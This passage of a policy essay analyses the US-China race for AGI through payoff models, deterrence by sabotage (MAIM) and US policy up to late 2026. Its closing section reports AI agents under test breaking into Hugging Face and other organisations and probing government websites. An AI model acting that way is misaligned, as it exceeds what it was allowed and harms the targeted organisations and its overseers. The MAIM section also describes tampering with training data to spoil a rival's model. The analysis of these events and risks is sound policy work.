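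Claims about AI's power change the payoffs instead. If an official believes that a state left behind will be at a "perpetual" disadvantage, the value of holding back alone might fall from 1 to −5. He should then hold back only if he is more than 87.5 percent sure that his rival will hold back too. If he also believes that whoever races may lose control of the AI, the value of racing might fall by 5 points whatever his rival does, and he should hold back if he is more than 25 percent sure. With these numbers, an official who is 60 percent sure that China will hold back would race after hearing only that AI is powerful, but would hold back after hearing that it is also hard to control. Critics of the safety movement say that something close to the first case is what went wrong, although the advocates had given both warnings.

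Cooperation looks much easier under Katzke and Futerman's own numbers. They value mutual restraint at 10, racing alone at 2, mutual racing at 1 and lone restraint at 0, so a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one in nine chance that its rival will do the same. (Their table swaps the values for racing alone and lone restraint, which would make restraint the better choice whatever the rival did.) They conclude that inspections could be far from perfect and still prevent a race. But if the threshold is that low, talk of China racing would seldom be enough to start an American race. Such talk should also affect officials less the more dangerous they believe a race to be.

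### Where the model may fail

In the model, two governments choose whether to race to build AGI, but private companies in the United States were already trying to build it. The US government could decline to start a programme and still appear to China to be racing.

Verifying a treaty is another difficulty. Katzke and Futerman draw on work by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who found that arms control is rare because inspections have to reveal enough to prove compliance without exposing a country's other military secrets. Katzke and Futerman do not expect a treaty on all general AI to succeed, because armies and businesses use it in such similar ways. They are more hopeful about superintelligence, because training it would take enormous data centres that satellites can see and that a country could keep separate from its military systems. They concede that this could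 change if developers learned to spread training over many sites or to do it with much less computing power. They say less about the problem that AI companies use their largest data centres to develop commercial products, so an inspector might struggle to tell the next product from a step towards superintelligence.

States may also judge the payoffs differently from outsiders. Katzke and Futerman describe a United States that is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of it. If it stops, it sees a 20 percent chance that China will build superintelligence, which it considers just as bad. A state that cares only about its own survival would go ahead at those odds, but would stop if it put the risk of losing control at 25 percent. So officials could take the safety movement's warning seriously and still race if they feared China more. The commission's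 silence about control therefore does not prove that its members had never heard the warning or had dismissed it.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum revise a prisoner's dilemma. The risks of a race lower the value of mutual racing from 2 to 1, and their doubts about decisive advantage lower the value of racing alone from 4 to 3, the same as mutual restraint. Holding back alone is worth 0. They say that racing is then no longer the dominant strategy, but this is only narrowly true. A state does equally well either way if its rival holds back, and better by racing if its rival races, so any doubt that the rival will hold back still favours racing. They do caution that only the order of the outcomes should be considered.

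Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's better argument is that a rival responds to what a state does. Suppose there is an 80 percent chance that China would hold back if the United States did, but only a 30 percent chance if the United States raced. On their revised payoffs, American restraint has an expected payoff of 2.4 and racing 1.6. The argument works only if Chinese leaders can see American restraint and have not already decided to race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum thought neither country was yet in an AGI race, so an American programme could start one.

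Katzke and Futerman thought the main obstacle to an agreement was political will rather than technology. A short version of their argument, *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America’s National Security*, published in AI Frontiers in April 2025, urged President Trump to force China to the negotiating table by opposing any attempt to build superintelligence "at home and abroad". Its language on China is as tough as race advocates', but its aim is for both countries to stop pursuing superintelligence.

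### Deterrence instead of a race

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also opposed a crash programme but had less faith in agreements. They named the commission as the source of a "monopoly strategy" in which one country builds superintelligence to dominate the rest. They imagined the government using emergency powers to send AI chips to a desert compound, where many of the best researchers would have to be Chinese nationals. They argued that satellites would easily find the site, and that China would try to stop the project rather than wait to see whether the United States used the system to dominate China or lost control of it. They thought the typical result would be extreme escalation and the worst would be human extinction.

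The desert compound described in *Superintelligence Strategy* was not part of the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission's proposal. The commission had asked for contracts with companies and priority for government orders, which could leave the work spread over many commercial sites. That would make the programme harder to destroy in one attack, but China would still have a reason to interfere, and a public law dedicated to "racing to and acquiring" AGI would do little to reassure Beijing.

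Hendrycks and his co-authors also dismissed a voluntary pause. They argued that governments could not verify it and that armies want the same dangerous capabilities that are supposed to trigger it. They relied instead on "mutual assured AI malfunction" (MAIM), by analogy with mutual assured destruction, in which rivals sabotage any state's attempt to gain sole control of superintelligence. Rivals might start by spying, then use well-placed or coerced insiders to tamper with training data, or hackers to disrupt training so that a model turns out badly. If that failed, they could launch open cyberattacks on a data centre's cooling system or power supply, and finally bomb it. A government that expects this has little reason to make the attempt. Hendrycks and his colleagues claimed that the great powers were already close to this position because data centres are so hard to defend. Building one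 underground would take three to five times as long, and spies and hackers could still get in.

They suggested that governments keep a threat of sabotage from turning into a war by making clear in advance which actions would provoke which responses, and by putting large data centres far from cities. They also recommended inspections, so that nobody attacks a facility that only runs ordinary AI services. But deterrence may be less automatic than the proposal assumes, because states sometimes let a rival gain a terrible weapon when stopping it looks worse. By the paper's own account, the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. It did not attack, and China tested a bomb in 1964.

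Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also argue that sabotage would only delay a project, because it cannot stop progress in chips and algorithms. They add that if companies learned to keep out hackers and spies, a rival would have only missiles left, and poor intelligence might lead it to fire at the wrong data centre. They do not reject deterrence altogether, because a race would also risk nuclear war and they could not tell which risk was greater.

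Two of the paper's three authors, Schmidt and Wang, had earlier promoted the rivalry that it tried to contain. Schmidt had chaired the 2021 national security commission on AI, and that year he complained that China was "not busy stopping things because of regulation". Wang said in May 2023 that the United States had to "make sure we move fastest on the technology". Mateusz took both remarks from a Foreign Affairs article by Helen Toner and two co-authors, who were reporting the view that safety rules would let China win. As late as January 2025, Schmidt called for American investment in open-source AI to counter the Chinese company DeepSeek, according to Nolan (2025), *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt sounds the alarm over a ‘Manhattan Project’*.

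Schmidt's and Wang's histories may have given the warning more weight in Washington than it would have had from Hendrycks alone, who directs the Center for AI Safety. Nolan's headline in Fortune named Schmidt and led with the warning, whereas the Observer had turned *Situational Awareness* into a call for a Manhattan Project. But neither Schmidt nor Wang had to give up much of his earlier position. Besides deterrence, the paper recommends export controls, domestic chip factories, a secure supply of drones, and the use of AI in military command and cyberattacks. Wang's company, Scale AI, could profit from such policies without any government AGI project.

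The paper also keeps the view of AI that had made a race attractive. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend viewing AI "through a national security lens" and devote a section to "superweapons", such as a missile shield or sensors that reveal every submarine. They compare a country with a monopoly on superintelligence to the conquistadors, and its rivals to the Aztecs. *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, a commentary from the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, compares this general way of talking about AGI to religious prophecy, in which a godlike machine arrives and throws the world into crisis. An official who accepted the conquistador comparison but overlooked the argument about sabotage would have a reason to build superintelligence first.

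The authors' plan depends on this picture, so they could hardly leave it out. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that the threat of sabotage restrains a government only if it thinks its rivals believe that superintelligence would be decisive or extremely dangerous. To make deterrence work, advocates would have to convince leaders in both Washington and Beijing that superintelligence would be one or the other. Leaders who accepted only that it would be decisive would hold the premise from which Aschenbrenner had argued for a race.

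## What happened to the proposal after 2024

By December 2026, two years after the commission's request, Congress had not funded a programme to acquire AGI, and the Pentagon had not announced a DX rating for AI chips or data centres. The closest legislative response is a section of the defence authorisation act that President Trump signed in December 2025. It requires the Pentagon to set up a steering committee to study where advanced AI, including AGI, is heading and what rivals are doing about it. The committee costs almost nothing and doesn't commit anyone to building anything. A classified programme could exist, as the original Manhattan Project did, but the commission had asked for a public law and contracts with well-known companies.

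### The commission's later reports

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission does not seem to have pressed the idea. All 12 members, including Michael Kuiken, who had proposed the programme, approved its *2025 Annual Report to Congress* (2025). None of the six hearings behind the report was devoted to AI. The top recommendation was now a single agency to enforce export controls and sanctions, according to Breaking Defense's *Congress should establish, fund new quantum tech initiative to beat China* (2025). The Tribune reported that another leading recommendation was in a classified annex and concerned the race with China in advanced technologies, including AI. The commission may therefore have repeated its proposal in secret, though it had made the proposal publicly the year before.

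In public, the commission treated quantum computing much as it had treated AGI. It wanted Congress to set a "quantum first" goal for 2030, with significant funding and a focus on codebreaking, drug discovery and materials. It argued that whoever led in quantum technology and AI would gain an "asymmetric and likely persistent advantage in intelligence and targeting". This argument weakens one of the better clues that Kuiken had absorbed ideas from safety writing. His talk of a "perpetual" disadvantage sounded like the literature on intelligence explosions, but a year later the commission predicted a lasting lead from a technology that safety writers had seldom discussed. Its members may think this way about any important invention, or they may have picked up the habit from thinking about AGI, since the quoted sentence covers both AI and quantum technology.

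By November 2026 Kuiken was the commission's vice chair, according to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026). That put him in a better position to ask for a crash programme, if he still wanted one, but the AI proposals described in Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026) did not include one. The commission wanted independent security checks on Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, before Americans use them in critical infrastructure or with sensitive data. It also wanted exporters of advanced AI chips to certify that sales to China would not use up manufacturing capacity that the United States needs.

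Two days later the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) released a joint report with similar concerns. It found that American companies already use Chinese open-weight models widely because they are cheap, adaptable and nearly as good as the best, and that no American open-weight model competes at that price and performance. The committee chairmen compared the danger to that of Huawei's network equipment, which rural carriers bought because it was affordable and then had to remove at public expense. They wanted the country to build an "American alternative". A company can win this race for customers without building AGI, and price may matter more than capability.

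Dean Ball guessed in 2024 that the commission had proposed the AGI programme to see how people would react. Its later reports fit that guess fairly well, although Kuiken had defended the idea in earnest. Some of the commission's members had also changed, and Jacob Helberg, the proposal's most vocal defender, had left to join the administration.

### Projects that took the name

The commission moved on to other subjects, but its comparison became popular in the executive branch. In early 2025 Energy Secretary Chris Wright began calling AI "the next Manhattan Project". His department identified 16 of its own sites as possible locations for data centres and in July chose four, including Oak Ridge in Tennessee, where the original project had enriched uranium. Private developers would build and power the data centres on federal land. President Biden had ordered a similar use of federal sites in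 his last week in office, without calling it a Manhattan Project.

People often mention Stargate alongside these schemes because Trump announced it at the White House on his second day in office. It is a private venture, in which OpenAI, SoftBank, Oracle and the Emirati fund MGX planned to invest $500 billion in data centres over four years. Trump offered to use emergency declarations to speed up their electricity supply but put in no public money. In its announcement, OpenAI said the partners hoped to develop AGI for the benefit of humanity.

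The Genesis Mission, a government programme, has a better claim to the Manhattan Project name. In the executive order that launched it on 24 November 2025, Trump called for a national effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". He told the energy secretary to combine the national laboratories' supercomputers and the government's scientific data into one platform, and use it to train models and AI agents that test hypotheses and automate research. The secretary had 60 days to list at least 20 scientific challenges in fields such as fusion, biotechnology and critical materials, and 270 days to show the platform working on at least one of them. The order provided no money and made the work subject to available appropriations. By September 2026 the government had announced more than $5 billion for the mission, according to a White House statement relayed in 1news.az's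 *Белый дом*.

| Project | State funding | Central control | AGI as the goal | Secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commission's proposal (2024) | Yes, through multiyear contracts | Priority for government orders; management left open | Yes | Not requested |
| Stargate (January 2025) | No | A private venture | A hope of OpenAI's | Ordinary commercial secrecy |
| Wright's data centre sites (2025) | Land, but not construction | Companies build and operate them | No | Public selection of sites |
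| Genesis Mission (November 2025) | Yes, more than $5 billion announced | Energy Department runs the platform | No, faster science | Public aims; vetted users and some classified work |

The government used the Manhattan Project's name for programmes that did not aim at AGI, and the companies trying to build AGI raised their money privately. None of the later projects is the programme the commission proposed, because none puts the state in charge of building AGI. The order for the Genesis Mission comes closest in its rhetoric and its reliance on a federal department, but a laboratory could meet all the order's deadlines with AI that is useful only to chemists and physicists.

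The sums also undermine part of the case for a state programme, the argument that only the state could afford to build AGI quickly. Stargate's partners alone planned to spend an average of $125 billion a year, well above the $80 billion that Levin and Maas had thought private firms could not afford. The Genesis Mission's entire announced budget would cover about three weeks of a programme on the scale that Levin and Maas described. By August 2026, the Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026) was treating public ownership mainly as a question of who should share in the wealth from the AI boom.

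The administration also preferred competition to a single project. In November 2025 an OpenAI executive suggested that the government might guarantee the company's borrowing for data centres. David Sacks, then Trump's chief adviser on AI, replied that there would be no federal bailout for AI. He said at least five American companies were building leading models, and if one failed, others would take its place. The managers of the original Manhattan Project also backed several methods at once, but they controlled all of them.

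In July 2025, Trump ordered faster permits for data centres, the one part of the commission's thinking that became policy. Helberg had mentioned them to Reuters in 2024, but AI companies had been asking for them anyway.

### The change of administration as a test

Several people with links to the safety movement, including Ben Buchanan and Tarun Chhabra, both formerly of CSET, left government when Trump returned to office in January 2025. Their replacements were mostly hostile to the movement. On his first day, Trump revoked Biden's main order on AI safety. In February, Vice President Vance told an international meeting in Paris that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future of AI. If people linked to the movement had been the main source of the rivalry with China, we would expect the rivalry to weaken after they left. If they had mainly supplied the belief that AGI was near and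 decisive, we would expect officials to keep competing with China but talk less about AGI.

The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 fits the second prediction much better. Its main title is *Winning the Race*, and it opens by claiming that the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI. But the winner in its account is the country with the largest "AI ecosystem", which will set global standards and gain broad economic and military benefits. The plan contains more than 90 measures, including more data centres, less regulation, and packages of American chips, models and software for export to allies.

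The plan also contains a measure similar to the DX rating but more limited. The Pentagon is to make agreements with cloud companies for priority access to computing power in a national emergency. The commission had wanted priority in peacetime because it thought the race had already begun.

A few weeks later Sriram Krishnan, a White House AI adviser and former venture capitalist, said the notion of imminent AGI was a harmful distraction and had been proved wrong. OpenAI had just released GPT-5, which many people found disappointing. Sacks also said that predictions of a rapid takeoff to AGI had failed, but neither man concluded that the race with China was over.

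The administration also dropped the worldwide framework for chip sales that Biden had issued in his last days in office. In December 2025 it agreed to let Nvidia sell its powerful H200 chips to approved Chinese customers (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). By May 2026 it had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, though none had shipped. Officials argued that America would win by getting the rest of the world to depend on its technology. A government competing for customers might make such sales, but it would hardly sell a rival the chips it needed if it expected a decisive contest over AGI.

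The test therefore suggests that the focus on AGI depended partly on safety-linked officials, but that the rivalry did not. Helberg's career supports the point about the rivalry. He wanted American technological dominance before the AGI proposal existed, and he kept pursuing it in office without an AGI programme. In December 2025, as an under secretary of state, he launched Pax Silica, a coalition of countries that aims to secure supplies of minerals, chips and AI infrastructure.

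Too much else changed at the same time for the test to show much. Some of the new officials came from venture capital and had commercial reasons to prefer exports and light regulation. Lau and colleagues attribute the H200 decision to months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. DeepSeek's cheap, open models appeared in the month the new administration took office and made the contest look more like a fight for users. Disappointment over GPT-5 gave officials a separate reason to doubt that AGI was near, although it came too late to shape the Action Plan.

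The test's starting point is also a problem. Safety-linked officials had worked in the Biden administration for four years, and some may have believed that AGI would be decisive, but that administration restricted exports and never started a crash programme. The commission that did propose one belonged to Congress and kept most of its members when the presidency changed hands. The test is therefore better evidence of where the executive branch got its interest in AGI than of where Kuiken got his.

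### Superintelligence returns

Thirteen months after Krishnan's remark, the executive branch was constantly talking about superintelligence. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) describes a month dominated by arguments over whether to slow down AI. A researcher resigned from Anthropic with a public warning about existential risk. Dario Amodei then published an essay calling on the industry to pace AI development. He asked for outside evaluators at the companies, coordination within the industry and eventually cooperation between countries. OpenAI joined the pledge to slow down and paused training of its most capable models.

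Trump called the warnings a "hoax" earlier that month and said that the country was "not going to be putting on brakes", the Associated Press reported. But on 29 September he signed a voluntary safety accord with the heads of leading AI companies. They agreed to internal controls and outside auditors, but no court can enforce the accord. Lau and colleagues note that Republican senators had meanwhile blocked attempts to speed two AI safety bills through the Senate.

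The same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in their documents. According to Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, the order defines "Super Intelligence" as whatever existing law calls artificial intelligence. According to Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”*, the law covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that people have set. That would seem to include email spam filters, so the term's use in government documents now doesn't necessarily indicate a race to superintelligence.

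Trump asked his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, to propose a new definition, which might be narrower. For now the order changes only a name, not the government's powers or spending. Hindustan Times attributes the name change to the technology's unpopularity, citing a poll in which 71 percent of respondents wanted stricter limits on AI and 73 percent would oppose a new data centre in their community. That explanation is about marketing and doesn't depend on any influence from Bostrom or Aschenbrenner.

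The "Super Intelligence Force", which Trump announced in early October, is a more serious sign of official interest because he chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead it. Clayton told The Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high", which closely resembles Kuiken's reasoning. However, Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* describes the force as a body that coordinates policy and has no laboratory. It has 120 days, until about the start of February 2027, to report on the technology's risks and opportunities and on what the government should do. According to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), it will consult consumers and religious organisations as well as AI companies. The force could still recommend a crash programme, but so far it has neither the money nor the goal that the commission wanted.

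The United States also began talking to China about AI. After Trump and Xi Jinping met in September, the United States announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and what it called a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Axios. China's statement called it an AI dialogue. Such talks can matter in a trust dilemma because they give officials more than rumours by which to judge the other side's intentions. But countries can talk and still race, as the United States and the Soviet Union did when they had a hotline while still building missiles.

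The administration's priorities had not changed when Kratsios addressed the UN Security Council that month. He promoted American technology and argued against new international bodies that might constrain innovation, according to Mondaq.

### Congress after the midterm elections

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and members discussed superintelligence mostly as a danger. *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a review by the law firm Crowell & Moring, lists support from members of both parties for regulation ranging from compulsory "kill switches" to bans on superintelligence. Representative Lori Trahan was redrafting a bill to require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. In *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* (2026), the Center for American Progress,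 a think tank close to the Democrats, called for a special committee of both houses to deal with the danger of automated AI research.

In 2024 Aschenbrenner treated automated research as what would make a national project necessary. Two years later legislators were considering how to supervise that research. Most of these bills may fail, because Trump can veto them and Democrats are well short of the two-thirds majorities needed to override him. But they show that officials can take recursive self-improvement seriously and ask for oversight instead of a race.

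Lawmakers continued to pursue competition with China alongside the safety bills. House leaders of both parties supported adding chip restrictions to the annual defence bill after revelations that some approved buyers had ties to China's military. One proposal would permanently bar China from buying the most advanced chips or using them remotely.

Some safety advocates welcomed this. Rob Wiblin hosts a podcast for 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that grew out of effective altruism. In his podcast essay *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, he argued that China may already be stealing the weights of American models. He wanted Congress to make companies fix this before they train more powerful models. He also thought stronger export controls would help the United States negotiate an AI treaty with China.

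These are security arguments, and the one about theft is nearly the same as Aschenbrenner's, but Wiblin uses them to support conditions on AI companies and eventually a treaty. He chose them partly because both parties already agreed with them. If the critics of security framing are right, he is taking the same risk, since a legislator could accept the argument about Chinese theft and ignore the treaty. He at least did not create the hostility toward China, because Congress was already drafting tougher chip controls.

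### Incidents, capabilities and advocacy

Officials paid much more attention to advocates' warnings about loss of control in September 2026 than in August 2025, when Krishnan dismissed imminent AGI. Advocates had been giving these warnings for years, and changes in AI systems explain the difference better than changes in their arguments. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a research group that evaluates AI, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. Anthropic disclosed that its own models had breached three organisations during tests, and OpenAI's agents later probed government websites. Anthropic also said that its model Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February, an estimate it made using its own models.

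These events explain the timing better than advocacy does. They also got officials' attention directly, because an intrusion into a government website is a security matter however anyone describes it. Executives paused training models despite strong commercial reasons to continue, which probably persuaded more people than another essay would have.

Advocates still influenced how people understood the incidents. Someone who had never heard of losing control of AI might have treated the break-ins as ordinary computer security failures and fixed the test environment. The proposals to audit recursive self-improvement or ban superintelligence use concepts that safety writers had developed over two decades. Amodei, who made the most prominent call to slow down, also came out of the AI safety movement. The incidents gave legislators a reason to act, and the movement already had some ideas about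 what to do.

Much of the public pressure came from neither source. In an exit poll that Crowell & Moring cite, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, but that category includes electricity prices and local opposition to construction. Voters also approved more than 40 ballot measures restricting data centres. Voting against a data centre because of electricity bills slows the race a little, even if the voter has no opinion about superintelligence.

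Amodei took the incidents as a reason to slow down, but Trump refused to, and Clayton worried about not being first. Critics of the safety movement had predicted that officials would believe in AI's power and discount the danger, and some officials apparently did. But by the autumn of 2026, officials no longer needed safety advocates to tell them that AI was powerful.
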